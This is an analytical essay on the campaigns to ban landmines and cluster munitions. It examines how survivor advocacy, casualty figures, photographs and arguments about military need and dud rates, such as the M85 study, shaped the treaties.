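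In Wellington in February 2008, the advocates argued directly with the governments that wanted a narrower ban. Soraj Ghulam Habib, a 16-year-old from Afghanistan who had lost his legs, spoke at the opening session. He told delegates that people laughed at him and took him for a beggar. He asked whether they still wanted to discuss "transition periods", "interoperability" and "exceptions" with him. A transition period would have let states keep using cluster munitions for some years after joining. Interoperability meant joint operations with allies outside the treaty. Vučković, who had handled the submunitions, told the conference that no model was safe.

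### From testimony to private meetings

The advocates could not speak in the formal negotiations on the prohibition in Dublin in May 2008. The coalition's weapons specialists were able to question governments in the open talks on the definition, so technical arguments were apparently easier to bring into the talks than personal ones. The advocates instead spent much of the conference lobbying delegations that had reservations about a complete ban. Brabant writes that they saw positions and attitudes shift from day to day.

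Britain is the best-documented case. One advocate later recalled asking a British delegate what he would do if he had a son in their position. The delegate was shocked, and answered that he could urge his government to sign. On the last day of the conference, John Duncan, the British disarmament ambassador, wrote an open letter to the survivors there. He wrote that he had not known during the 1999 Kosovo campaign what cluster munitions did after a war. He hoped his part in the treaty would help to "redress the balance", and said the survivors' fortitude and good humour had inspired him.

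The letter is good evidence that the survivors affected Duncan, but weaker evidence that they affected British policy. He wrote it two days after Britain had announced that it would give up its cluster munitions, when a gracious letter carried no risk, and the decision was up to ministers in London whom most of the advocates had never met. An essay on the website E-International Relations credits the Cluster Munition Coalition's coordinated lobbying with wearing down British resistance. That lobbying included technical evidence and domestic pressure as well as the advocates' meetings, and nobody has measured how much the meetings contributed.

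Their lobbying is more directly linked to Afghanistan's signature, a decision one government made soon after a survivor had asked for it. Afghanistan signed on 3 December 2008, the day the treaty opened for signature in Oslo, and Brabant attributes this to intense lobbying by one of the advocates. However, Brabant co-founded the group, and other people were also pressing the Afghans. A minister later told the advocates' support staff that his country had been under "a lot of pressure" over the treaty, but he did not say from whom.

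In a rough comparison of the advocates' other home countries, some joined the treaty and others did not. According to Handicap International's *Advocacy with Victims* (2013), the group had grown to 32 people from 12 countries. Afghanistan and Lebanon had joined the treaty, but Serbia and Tajikistan, the other two countries the first members came from, had not signed it. Serbia had hosted the conference where Vučković spoke. In Tajikistan, Umarbek Pulodov, one of the original ten, got a meeting at the foreign ministry in 2009 and toured the affected regions by bus in 2010 to win support. Vietnam, Ethiopia and the United States also had advocates but stayed out. Cambodia stayed out at the signing too, although Coghlan counted its government among the leaders of the campaign and it had perhaps the world's longest tradition of survivor activism.

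These countries differed in many other ways, including their neighbours, their allies and the stocks they held. Still, the record suggests that a survivor's appeal could persuade a government that was already close to signing, but did much less when a government had a firm reason to refuse.

### What the evaluation found

Handicap International commissioned an external evaluation of the initiative, which Ruth Mayne completed in July 2009. She drew on accounts from diplomats and negotiators who had dealt with the advocates. One said the group "got us away from victims as numbers". Another said that survivors were part of the treaty's purpose, so their presence brought the subject to life. A third said that being with survivors was different from the usual work of diplomats and military experts, who discuss the technical details of weapons without seeing what they do to people.

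Mayne concluded that when affected people deal personally with officials, it can make a powerful difference to how officials see an issue and can "contribute, alongside other factors, to influencing government positions". Brabant cites the same evaluation but goes further, writing that the testimonies indicate the lobbying was "critical to changing national policy". The quotations that he and Handicap International published support Mayne's wording better than his, because they describe how diplomats felt and what they came to understand, but rarely mention a government changing its instructions.

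Interviews like these cannot settle the question. The people Mayne quotes had taken part in a successful negotiation and were talking about people they had come to admire. There was no comparison group, such as similar delegations that had never met a survivor. The initiative also had no policy target of its own to be judged against, because it followed the coalition's changing goals. The diplomats may be right about their own motives, but people often overestimate the influence of the most memorable cause of a decision.

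### From survivors' demands to treaty text

The advocates wanted the treaty to include a complete ban and strong duties to help victims. They made many of their demands in public before the treaty was final, so those demands can be compared with the final text.

| Demand | Who made it, and where | Result in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data on victims | Dejan Dikić, Belgrade | Required by Article 5 |
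| Make one office responsible for assistance | Dikić, Wellington | Required by Article 5 |
| A national plan with a timetable | Dikić, Wellington | Required by Article 5, with a budget |
| Include survivors in decisions | Dikić, Wellington | Article 5 requires close consultation and active involvement |
| Recognise families and communities as victims | Dusica Vučković, Wellington | Included in the definition in Article 2 |
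| No transition period | Habib, Wellington | None |
| No exceptions for particular models | Sladjan Vučković and Habib, Wellington | A narrow exemption |
| No concession on joint operations | Habib, Wellington | Article 21 permits them |

The advocates got nearly everything they asked for on victim assistance, but mixed results on the prohibition. The mine treaty had left help to states with the means to provide it. Article 5 of the cluster munition treaty binds every member with victims in its territory, adds psychological support, and lists steps that outsiders can check, such as having a plan and a responsible office.

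The wide definition of a victim follows a point Dusica Vučković had made in Wellington, where she asked delegates whether the victim was only the person hit by the bomb or also those close to that person. She said the true number of victims was much larger than the statistics showed. Dikić told journalists in Dublin that the text was strong because survivors had helped write it.

"Involved" is probably the right word for the survivors' part in Article 5, because much of it had other sources. Its list of steps is largely based on a proposal from fourteen states, twelve of them Latin American. Governments had just agreed a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and members of the mine treaty had been working on national plans since 2004, after learning how little a vague promise achieved. Governments had also promised care for survivors in the Oslo Declaration, seven months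 before the Ban Advocates began. Survivors contributed by asking for specific duties, and by continuing to ask in front of the people who would vote on them.

It is also hard to tell which demands began with the survivors. Dikić's speech in Wellington called for measurable objectives and a standard format for reports, in the language of an aid manager. Handicap International trained the advocates in treaty law and public speaking, and some of them delivered statements on behalf of the coalition. A close match between a speech and a treaty article may mean only that the same experts advised both the speaker and the governments, although the advocates may have agreed with every word they delivered, and Dikić clearly knew his subject.

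Even so, the case that survivors influenced the rules on assistance is much stronger than the case that they influenced the ban. Their demands were specific, the treaty text matches them, and the diplomats who heard them say they mattered. Assistance was also easier to agree on, because it didn't require armies to give up weapons. Borrie reports that strong rules on assistance already had clear collective support at the Vienna conference in December 2007, while governments were still fighting over which weapons to ban.

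Military interests opposed the prohibition, and survivors were among the many people pushing for it. Borrie writes that a technical report on the failures of one submunition, the M85, made a strong impression in Vienna. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, credits campaigning organisations more broadly with moving questions about the use of force out of closed circles of commanders and diplomats. Survivors helped with that, since generals could hardly dismiss Vučković as ignorant about submunitions. But the survivors' demands failed on joint operations with the United States, where the resistance was strongest.

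### Were the survivors exhibits?

Asking survivors to tell diplomats how they were injured raises an uncomfortable charge of tokenism, that campaigners put survivors on display for their wounds and kept the decisions for themselves. Handicap International warns against this twice in its guide to working with victims.

The guide contains a fair amount of evidence for the charge. The organisation looked for people with moving stories and chose whom to bring to each meeting according to what the campaign wanted from it. The coalition set the goals. The advocates were volunteers whose expenses were paid, and some struggled to earn a living between conferences. Training in coping with trauma began only in 2009, two years after the first testimonies. Staff admitted that the name "Ban Advocates", which gave the group standing with officials, also encouraged outsiders to see its members as a type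 rather than as individuals.

Survivors gave different accounts of campaigning. One said that repeating the story meant fighting back emotion every time and sometimes felt like too much, but that the cause was important enough to keep coming back. Another had begun to forget the accident after meeting people from other countries who had been through the same thing. Lynn Bradach, an American whose son, a marine, died clearing submunitions in Iraq, joined partly to hold her government responsible. Bounmy Vichack, a survivor from Laos, believed that his advocacy had helped him get a civil service job of a kind that disabled people there rarely get. Others used what they had learned to start their own organisations in Tajikistan and Serbia.

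Dikić argued that survivors contributed knowledge as well as emotion. At a conference in 2010, he said that only victims knew the true nature of cluster munitions, while diplomats and military experts had largely theoretical knowledge. This is overstated, since deminers and surgeons also know a good deal. But survivors could still claim to be expert witnesses, and Vučković, who had been both a deminer and a victim, fitted that description.

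Some advocates complained about how the project treated them. Interpreters summarised instead of translating, and one member with no support staff nearby felt alone. The most pointed complaint was about governments. One advocate described going to conference after conference to lobby officials at home and abroad, only for the government to send junior staff, "and we know that it is just for show".

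These answers come from a small and sympathetic sample. Handicap International interviewed at length five advocates whom it had chosen, trained and supported. It did not set out to measure the initiative's impact. People who had dropped out or refused at the start might have been less positive. One of the five remembered that nobody else in his village had been willing to talk to the organisation's researcher.

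Article 5 of the cluster munition treaty obliges members to involve victims in decisions, which offers another way to judge whether governments wanted survivors' advice or only their presence. In 2009, before the treaty took effect, campaigners surveyed 1,645 survivors of mines and other explosive remnants in 25 countries, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2009) reported that they rarely took part in decisions meant to benefit them. By 2019 most members had taken some steps to consult survivors, but the campaigners' monitoring report, quoted by Hunt, generally found "no indication" that governments considered or acted on what they heard.

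Some survivors' groups were exceptions. One in Bosnia and Herzegovina gained a role in drafting the country's official statement on assistance, and one in El Salvador monitored how the government carried out the mine treaty, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2013). Both groups worked in their own countries, where they could return to the same officials year after year.

*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners. It reports that funding cuts and stricter visa rules, especially for the United States, now keep survivors away from international meetings. Campaigns have turned to video links and recorded messages, and the clinic advises them to warn survivors about the risks of publicity and of reliving the trauma. Survivors can still send recorded testimony like Vučković's to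 a conference, but they lose the chance to approach a delegate in the corridor and ask what he would do if it were his son.

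## How did images and casualty figures turn an ordinary weapon into a crisis?

Most people who turned against mines had never met a survivor, but they had seen photographs of amputees and read estimates of how many people mines killed and maimed. For most of their history, mines were weapons "of no particular ill repute", as the political scientist Richard Price wrote in 1998. Critics at first called them barbarous and cowardly, but armies gradually came to accept them as lawful, defensive and militarily indispensable, according to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), which draws on Price's work. To change that view, campaigners had to show that the harm was widespread and came from mines in particular, not from war in general.

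### A pattern in the hospital records

Doctors had also been slow to single out mines. Robin Coupland, a surgeon with the ICRC, wrote in *Antipersonnel mines* (1997) that until recently the medical literature had treated mine injuries like any other wound from conventional weapons. He thought that only people who had operated on many mine victims understood how much worse these injuries were.

Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, reviewed the records of 757 patients injured by mines and treated at two ICRC hospitals, and found three patterns of injury. People who stepped on a buried mine lost a foot or leg. Those standing further from the explosion had fragment wounds scattered over the body and seldom lost a limb. Those handling a mine had severe injuries to the hands, and sometimes to the face and chest. Smith, Devine and colleagues (2017), in *Injury profile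 suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, call this description an important basis of the campaign for a ban.

Hospitals treat only the victims who reach them, and *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) describes the ICRC's experience as "only an indicator of the problem". Other organisations were encountering mines at the same time, and Williams writes that all of them had to rearrange their programmes. When these groups compared notes, they found that what each could have treated as a local nuisance was an obstacle in dozens of countries, with a common cause they could campaign against.

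Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (1993), written with Physicians for Human Rights, combined seven country studies with an investigation of who made and sold mines, for which the researchers had obtained classified US documents under the Freedom of Information Act. They called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion", a comparison that would be convincing only if the numbers were very large.

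### An injury that names its cause

The argument for the importance of a characteristic injury is that the wound itself identifies the weapon, so campaigners don't have to prove the connection case by case. A missing foot in a farming village years after a war points to a mine, whereas a bullet wound gives a viewer no reason to object to one kind of rifle. The injury also lasts, so a photographer can still take the picture ten years after the explosion. Rosert and Sauer consider limb loss critical to the case against mines, as blindness was to the case against laser weapons designed to blind.

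Amputees were a common sight in the worst-affected countries. The ICRC estimated that one Cambodian in 236 was an amputee, compared with one person in 22,000 in the United States. Another estimate from the 1990s was one in 384, still more than fifty times the US rate.

However, the injuries in the typical photograph were less common among mine victims than they seemed. In a later ICRC series of 4,616 patients, which Smith and colleagues summarise, only 23 per cent had the injuries of someone who had stepped on a mine. A layman would have struggled to tell most of the others from people wounded by a shell or grenade. The three-pattern classification may even have encouraged doctors to overlook injuries that did not fit it. *Pattern of blast injuries. A systematic review* notes that researchers who used it often recorded only the pattern and left such injuries unreported or unexplained.

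For surgeons, though, a lost leg was quite a precise clue to the type of explosive. Smith and colleagues studied 100 people who had lost limbs to improvised explosive devices around Kandahar, Afghanistan. Seventy had lost more than one limb, compared with about a tenth of the ICRC's patients who had stepped on factory-made mines.

### What the public saw

Price thought that photographs, such as portraits of amputees, showed what mines did and to whom in a way that military language and casualty tables did not. Officers discussed mines in terms of barriers and delay, and statisticians counted victims without naming them.

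The landmine campaign planned its use of pictures early. *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* (Rutherford, 1999) describes travelling photograph exhibitions, and videos that campaigners showed to policymakers as well as the public. Campaigners first steered journalists towards the victims. Once those stories had lost their novelty, the press turned to whether the weapon was lawful, and news organisations in most regions began to endorse a ban. If Rutherford has the order right, the pictures drew attention to the legal argument, which then had to persuade people without them.

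The ICRC, which normally persuades governments in private, began its first media campaign in November 1995, a few weeks after the CCW talks in Vienna failed. That year, Handicap International began piling up shoes in French city squares. In August 1997 it put up the Broken Chair, a giant wooden chair with one leg torn off, in front of the UN's headquarters in Geneva. Neither display included a wounded person. A shoe could represent few other weapons, but these displays worked because passers-by already knew that mines blow off feet and legs.

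Diana, Princess of Wales, drew more attention than any exhibition. In January 1997, photographers followed her as she walked in body armour and a visor along a cleared lane through an Angolan minefield. She visited Bosnia in August and died on the 31st, the day before negotiators met in Oslo to settle the treaty. News coverage of her death and her work on mines continued during the negotiations.

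### The estimates, and the later counts

The best-known casualty figures came from the US State Department, which estimated in 1993 that mines killed or injured 150 people a week, and in 1994 raised the estimate to 500 a week, or 26,000 a year. The number of victims is unlikely to have more than tripled in a year, so most of the increase probably came from changes in officials' information or assumptions. Campaigners, UN agencies and newspapers repeated the higher figure for the rest of the decade, usually adding that some 110 million mines lay in the ground.

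That second number was even less reliable. Green Left's *Landmines* quotes official estimates for Angola alone that ranged from 9 million to 20 million, or two mines for each inhabitant. Days before governments signed the treaty, Chris Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign, listed "over 100 million mines" among the fictions about the weapon and wrote that nobody knew the true number (*Antipersonnel landmines*, 1997).

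In September 1998 the State Department cut its landmine estimate from 80–110 million to 60–70 million. Department official Eric Newsom said that people had earlier been making "best guesses", according to the Acronym Institute. *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999), from the campaigners' new annual survey, Landmine Monitor, also describes how figures in government and UN documents, "repeated and reprinted", had become "reality". It reports that Kuwait was supposed to have 7 million mines after the Gulf War, but clearance teams found 1.7 million. Egypt's figure of 23 million apparently included every kind of munition, and a closer look at the records suggested about 2 million mines.

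The lower numbers did not necessarily weaken the campaigners' case. In the mid-1990s, the UN and the US government estimated that armies laid 2.5 million mines a year while clearance teams removed 80,000. At that rate, clearing 100 million mines would have taken 1,250 years even if no one laid any more, which made the problem seem hopeless. Human Rights Watch recorded that by 1998 most experts thought more mines were coming out of the ground than going in. Karl Inderfurth, who ran American demining policy, called the revised total "still staggering, but clearly more manageable" in the U.S. State Department's *Inderfurth Puts Number of Landmines at 60-70 Million* (1998). He thought the world could solve the problem by 2010, which was too optimistic.

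The number of mines is also a poor measure of the harm. In 1996, Norwegian People's Aid spent three months clearing a village in Mozambique that all 10,000 inhabitants had abandoned for fear of mines, and found four mines.

Systematic monitoring of casualties began in 1999, and the counts were far below the old estimate.

| Period | Killed or injured per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | about 7,800 | State Department estimate (150 a week) |
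| 1994 | about 26,000 | State Department estimate (500 a week) |
| 1999–2003 | more than 8,000 | Landmine Monitor's count |
| 2001 | 15,000–20,000 | Landmine Monitor's estimate, unreported cases included |
| 2008 | 5,197 | Landmine Monitor's count |

Even these counts overstate the toll of anti-personnel mines, because they include casualties from anti-vehicle mines and unexploded ordnance. According to Landmine Monitor's *Casualties and Data Collection* (2009), anti-personnel mines caused about 30 per cent of the casualties it had recorded over the decade, and mines of unknown type caused another 13 per cent. The news site Common Dreams reports that campaigners recorded 165,724 casualties from mines and other remnants of war from 1999 to 2024. At 26,000 casualties a year, it would have taken less than six and a half years to reach that total.

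The gap may exist because the estimate was too high or because the real number had fallen, but the monitors also certainly missed people. In 2001 they found 7,987 casualties but thought the true figure was about twice that, according to the Mail & Guardian. Household surveys support the view that casualties were undercounted. *Public health, conflict and human rights* cites a 1995 survey in Mozambique that found far more deaths and injuries from mines than routine reporting had suggested. Across Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, 6 per cent of households had a member who had been killed or injured by a mine. Several of the worst wars had also ended before 1999, so the monitors did not count their heaviest casualties.

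Landmine Monitor concluded that nobody can now judge how accurate the estimate of 26,000 casualties was. But it was useful for showing progress as well as for raising the alarm. The U.S. State Department's *Protecting Lives, Restoring Livelihoods* (2004) compared it with reported casualties for 2002, which were less than half as many, and credited the difference to mine clearance and other aid. Some of the improvement was surely real, but the comparison was between a guess at all casualties and a count of the known ones.

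### Counting the victims of cluster munitions

Cluster munitions caused no injury as recognizable as the missing foot of a landmine victim. Their fragments cause wounds much like those of other explosives, and local officials often recorded the victims under unexploded ordnance in general. Campaigners could not expect an audience to identify the weapon from the wound, so they needed casualty figures more than landmine campaigners did.

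Handicap International began counting cluster munition casualties in April 2006 and published its first results on 2 November, five days before the CCW's review conference. That report, *Fatal Footprint* (2006), recorded 11,044 casualties, 98 per cent of them civilians. The organization's *Circle of Impact* (2007), published the following May, a week before governments met in Lima, raised the total to 13,306 in 25 countries and areas.

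The researchers drew on at least 45 sources, including mine-clearance databases, household and community surveys, hospitals, aid organisations and the press. They compared records with one another, interviewed experts and visited some of the affected countries. They left out estimates and many records that lacked detail or that they could not verify, so their total was a cautious minimum. Handicap International thought it had found only about a tenth of the casualties, so Mail & Guardian's *Civilians main cluster bomb victims* (2006) mentioned a possible total of 100,000. The organisation's press release for the second study was headed *Hundreds of millions of people affected by 440 million cluster submunitions*, although there were only 13,306 confirmed cases.

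The civilian share of casualties, 98 per cent, needs more careful interpretation than the total. Few countries recorded casualties during attacks, when soldiers were most likely to be among them, and armies did not always release what they knew. Most records came from civilian programmes working after the fighting. The figure is therefore good evidence about who is harmed by unexploded submunitions, but a poor guide to casualties during attacks. Armies did not dispute it, and one military representative asked the researchers, "Why are you surprised?" when they expressed shock.

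Disarmament Insight's *Drawing a circle around cluster munitions* (2007) called the studies "cautious steps" towards a picture that was still very incomplete, and said the second report mattered mainly for its timing. It also questioned the accompanying claim that 55 countries were already moving towards a prohibition, because several governments going to Lima still considered the weapon useful.

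### What the critics objected to

The campaigners have a partial defence against the charge of inflated numbers. The worst figures came from governments and the UN, which gave them more authority than campaigners alone could have, and the campaign's own researchers helped to correct them. But the corrections came after the treaty, and Giannou's article shows that people inside the movement had doubts before the signing.

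Critics also questioned the choice of victims in the pictures. Rosert and Sauer write that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims of mines "despite data to the contrary", and Giannou listed the civilian majority among his fictions. Later records give the campaigners more support. Civilians made up 81 per cent of recorded casualties in 2005 and 61 per cent in 2008, when many soldiers were stepping on mines in Colombia and Myanmar. At one emergency hospital in northern Iraq, they were 97 per cent of 285 mine patients, according to *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq*. The civilian share depends heavily on whether casualties are counted during a war or after it. A weapon can also violate the rule of distinction even if most of its victims are soldiers.

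Still, the emphasis on civilians left out many victims. About 90 per cent of the casualties in Landmine Monitor's first decade were men and boys. In 2008, four-fifths of the people killed or injured by anti-personnel mines were adults, nearly all of them men. Many of these men were soldiers, as several of the best-known Cambodian campaigners had been. The rule against unnecessary suffering exists to protect soldiers, but posters of wounded soldiers had less appeal than posters of wounded children. Pictures of children represented the victims of cluster munitions more accurately, since children were about half of those recorded.

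Another complaint is that such pictures invite pity and leave out politics. A portrait of an amputee doesn't show who laid the mine, who sold it or what the war was about. Handicap International wrote that it wanted to establish the context "not of the conflicts or their perpetrators" but of the harm that followed. Yet the same report includes a year-by-year timeline naming users of cluster munitions, from the United States in Laos and Vietnam to Israel and Hezbollah in 2006. The landmine campaign tied its pictures to a demand that governments could accept or refuse. Leaving blame out of the photographs probably made it easier for past users to join the treaties, but it probably also set back people who wanted those users held accountable.

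The hardest criticism to answer is that the imagery reduced people to their wounds. *Circle of Impact* includes the story of three children in Baghdad who picked up a submunition in 2003. An American who handled compensation claims recounts that one boy lost an arm, the other lost an eye, and the girl had burns down one side. He was able to pay their father $3,000. The story does not give the children's names. News reports often did better. De Ron (2006), in *98 Percent of Cluster Bomb Victims are Civilians*, introduced Adnan, a six-year-old boy in Kosovo who picked up a yellow metal object on a family swimming trip. But his story, too, was used to illustrate a percentage. Handicap International's own remedy was to train survivors to speak for themselves, which it began doing a few months after its second study.

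### Did any of it change decisions?

People who took part in the landmine campaign generally believed that images of victims helped change government policy. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, said that governments could no longer ignore technology that brought Angola and Cambodia into people's living rooms. The other evidence is mostly about timing, and it suggests that the most famous images played a smaller role than their reputation implies. Belgium and Norway had given up mines before the ICRC's media campaign began, and Axworthy invited governments to sign a ban treaty three months before Princess Diana walked through the Angolan minefield. Britain changed its policy in May 1997, soon after her visit, but it had just elected a new government that had promised to do so.

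The medical evidence and the early photographs could have influenced all these decisions, since they came first, perhaps indirectly by persuading journalists and voters that there was a problem for ministers to solve. But the same material reached countries that did not join. In 1997, American campaigners drove 7,500 miles in five weeks and spoke in more than 75 cities, and the United States still refused to sign.

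The timing makes it seem more likely that the cluster munition studies influenced governments. Handicap International reports that the number of states supporting a ban rose from six to 25 during the CCW conference in November 2006, which opened days after *Fatal Footprint* appeared. However, those 25 states had endorsed less than a ban on all cluster munitions, and they had just watched the war in Lebanon. Norway's governing parties had promised action before the research began, and its foreign ministry helped to pay for the second study. The figures were more useful to Norway for persuading other governments than for deciding its own position.

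## How did campaigners make governments justify the weapons?

Photographs and casualty figures persuaded people that mines and cluster munitions did terrible harm, but not that a total ban was the remedy. A government could accept all the evidence and still propose better fences, stricter rules or more reliable fuzes. Campaigners needed arguments against the weapons themselves, including the versions armies described as safe. They compared them to weapons states had already renounced, questioned whether armies needed them, and refused to bargain over improved models. In the cluster munition talks, they also persuaded the organisers to reverse the burden of proof, so that governments had to justify keeping a weapon.

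### Grafting a new ban onto an old one

Richard Price uses the term "grafting" for tying a new prohibition to one that people already accept. Campaigners against mines grafted their demand onto the ban on chemical weapons. States had outlawed the use of poison gas in war in 1925, and in 1993 they signed a convention against making and keeping it. Gas and mines both harm whoever is there, and both struck many people as an underhand way to kill. In 1994 UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wanted mines placed in the same legal and ethical category as chemical and biological weapons.

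Comparing mines to chemical weapons stigmatized mines and also weakened the argument that armies could use them carefully. The chemical weapons ban covers a whole category, so no army can justify using gas by promising to be careful. Officers who defended their fenced and mapped minefields were making the same argument. Still, the comparison was a choice, since mines also resemble artillery shells, which nobody has banned. And by the 1990s few armies depended on gas, while most had mines in their stores.

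Ten years later the mine ban was an accepted rule, and campaigners could present a ban on cluster munitions as an extension of it, because an unexploded submunition in a field threatens a farmer much as a mine does. Borrie recounts that the organisers of the Oslo process based the wording of their first draft, for the Lima meeting in May 2007, largely on the Mine Ban Treaty. But governments could answer that better fuzes would leave fewer duds, and much of the argument over the next year was about that claim.

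In November 2007, campaigners and UN agencies tried comparing cluster munitions with unsafe consumer products. They took out a half-page advertisement in the *International Herald Tribune* with pictures of a toy truck, a teddy bear, a toy necklace and an M85 submunition, and asked which of these products could kill children but had not been recalled. Patricia Lewis, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, had made a related argument at the Oslo conference that February. She compared cluster munitions with avian flu and climate change, where governments had incomplete evidence but knew enough to act.

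Petrova sees the two campaigns as examples of immanent critique, which means judging a practice by principles that its defenders already profess. Campaigners argued that the armies' own justifications for these weapons did not satisfy existing principles of the laws of war. More radical critics object that this approach leaves those laws intact and makes war with approved weapons look respectable. Petrova accepts that the campaigns did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war, but argues that the treaties restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy.

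### Did armies need the weapons?

A ban on mines would have been hard to win if armies could have shown that mines were indispensable. In 1996 the ICRC published a study of how armies had used mines in 26 conflicts since 1940, written by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance. He found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. A minefield delays an attacker for long only if soldiers watch it and can fire on anyone who tries to cross. It also takes time and money to lay and maintain, and armies under pressure seldom marked and mapped their mines as their own manuals required. Dozens of officers from various countries endorsed his conclusions.

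In April of that year, 15 retired American commanders published an open letter in the *New York Times* asking President Clinton to support a ban. One was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The commanders' rank mattered as much as their reasons, because a minister could hardly tell them, as he might tell a surgeon, that they did not understand defence.

Blagden's test was demanding, though, because few single weapons decide a war. Officers usually lay mines for more modest purposes, such as gaining an hour's delay or warning of a night attack. The serving American chiefs of staff still defended mines, above all in Korea. The study was better evidence that armies could manage without mines than that mines were useless.

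Some scholars hold that states ban only weapons they no longer want. Petrova rejects this view, but the campaigners' own claim that mines were of little use gives it some support. So does French policy on cluster munitions. A French official told Borrie that an internal review, apparently completed just before the Wellington conference of February 2008, had judged most of France's stock to be of limited use and at least partly replaceable by newer weapons. The United States, by contrast, depended heavily on cluster munitions, which in 2004 made up more than 80 per cent of its army's fire support capability, and it stayed out of the treaty. Britain fits the view less well. Its defence secretary, Des Browne, was still insisting in January 2008 that the army needed its M85 submunitions, but the government gave them up four months later.

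American officials also argued that cluster munitions often did much less collateral damage than large single bombs would do on the same mission. That may be true of the attack itself, but it is harder to maintain once one counts the people harmed by duds afterwards.

### Refusing the better mine

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines refused to discuss which models of mine might be acceptable. The most tempting compromise was a mine that destroys itself after a set time. If it worked, soldiers would have their barrier and a farmer could plough the field the next season. But until such a mine destroys itself, a child can set it off as easily as a soldier can, just as with older mines, and some fail to destroy themselves. A rule favouring self-destructing mines would also have let rich countries keep their weapons while poorer ones gave up theirs, which poorer governments had little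 reason to accept. Refusing also had a practical advantage, because more than a thousand organisations could repeat a demand for a total ban, while few could have argued about the reliability of a particular fuze.

A partial ban that exempted weapons with self-destruct mechanisms might have brought in some of the states with the largest stocks. If the mechanisms had been as reliable as their makers said, it might even have protected more civilians than a full ban. The campaigners rejected it because they expected that permitting any model would keep the whole category acceptable.

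Their concern about loopholes also explains a dispute over the word "primarily". The CCW's amended protocol of 1996 defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A government could therefore have kept a mine that killed passers-by by arguing that its primary purpose was to stop vehicles or close a runway. Campaigners and the ICRC pressed governments to remove the word, and it does not appear in the Mine Ban Treaty.

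Even so, the negotiators made a concession on anti-vehicle mines. States may fit them with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when somebody tampers with it or intentionally disturbs it. Campaigners and the ICRC conclude from the word "intentionally" that the treaty bans the mine if an unintentional touch can set off the device, but not every government agrees.

### Who had to prove the case?

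An army may normally use a weapon until somebody shows that it breaks an existing rule or persuades states to write a new one. Critics have to assemble the evidence, often after the weapon has hurt people. The Oslo Declaration used the phrase "unacceptable harm" but did not settle whether critics would have to prove the harm or users would have to disprove it.

The Lima draft defined a "prohibited cluster munition" very broadly and excluded only certain weapons whose submunitions carry sensors. But governments that wanted to keep their stocks took the phrase to mean that the treaty would ban some cluster munitions and permit others. By the autumn, campaigners feared that the core group's next draft would divide the weapons into good and bad. On 26 October Thomas Nash, the coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, wrote to all seven governments in the group to argue for an approach campaigners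 called "define, ban, then exclude". Negotiators would define the weapon broadly, ban all of it, and only then consider exclusions. Nash reasoned that governments would then need stronger evidence to justify an exception.

Don MacKay, who was to run the discussion, came to much the same view because he needed an orderly debate and found it easier to ask "what's out and what's in". The draft that Austria circulated in November no longer mentioned unacceptable harm. Its general rule barred members from ever using or possessing cluster munitions, which it defined as munitions designed to release explosive submunitions. Three lettered lines containing only dots followed the words "It does not mean the following". A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to use one of those lines to exclude it from the definition.

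At the Vienna conference that December, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that accurate and reliable cluster munitions were acceptable. They cited the ICRC, which had criticised "inaccurate" and "unreliable" such weapons. The ICRC's delegates replied sharply that these words described the faults of nearly every cluster munition armies had used, and were not criteria for exceptions.

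In *Reversing the Burden of Proof*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2012) points out that campaigners have shifted the burden of proof to governments as a tactic in particular campaigns, but have not made this a general rule. She wonders what would happen if governments regularly had to document the harm their weapons do and justify using them. Her model is the precautionary principle in environmental health, under which doubt about a product's safety can be enough to restrict it.

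### The M85 and the 1 per cent

The Israeli-designed M85 was the strongest candidate for a good cluster munition. The version at issue had a back-up mechanism meant to destroy the submunition if its main fuze failed. Britain and, at first, Norway presented it as the gold standard. Its makers and users put the failure rate at about 1 per cent, based on tests.

Israel fired M85 submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006. At the Oslo conference the following February, Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid showed delegates a short film that the Australian photographer John Rodsted had made there. Rodsted had walked through a field filming unexploded submunitions in close-up, and at one point he counted seven in a line. He concluded that M85s with self-destruct mechanisms "simply do not work". The film had a powerful effect on the delegates, but it could not settle the argument over the weapon's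 reliability, because even a failure rate of 1 per cent would leave some submunitions unexploded.

Østern wanted to measure the failure rate, and had been considering a study since May 2006, before the war in Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid had clearance teams there after the war, and Chris Clark, who directed the UN's clearance work there, assigned them sites known to contain M85s. Østern wrote up the results with Colin King, a former British army specialist in explosive ordnance, and Ove Dullum, a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. In their report, which they presented in Vienna in December 2007, they estimated that about 10 per cent of the M85s had failed, ten times the expected rate. They also rejected the distinction some governments made between hazardous and non-hazardous duds, because in their experience every dud endangered clearance teams and civilians.

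The effect of the two rates on the ground depends on how many submunitions an army fires. A launcher fires twelve American M26 rockets in a full salvo, and each rocket carries 644 submunitions, for a total of 7,728.

| Failure rate | Unexploded submunitions from one salvo |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 77 |
| 10 per cent | about 773 |

The M26 carries an older submunition than the M85, so these figures illustrate the scale rather than measure a real attack. But they show why campaigners didn't want a treaty that set a maximum failure rate. Even if the submunitions failed only as often as the manufacturer promised, one salvo would leave dozens of live explosives.

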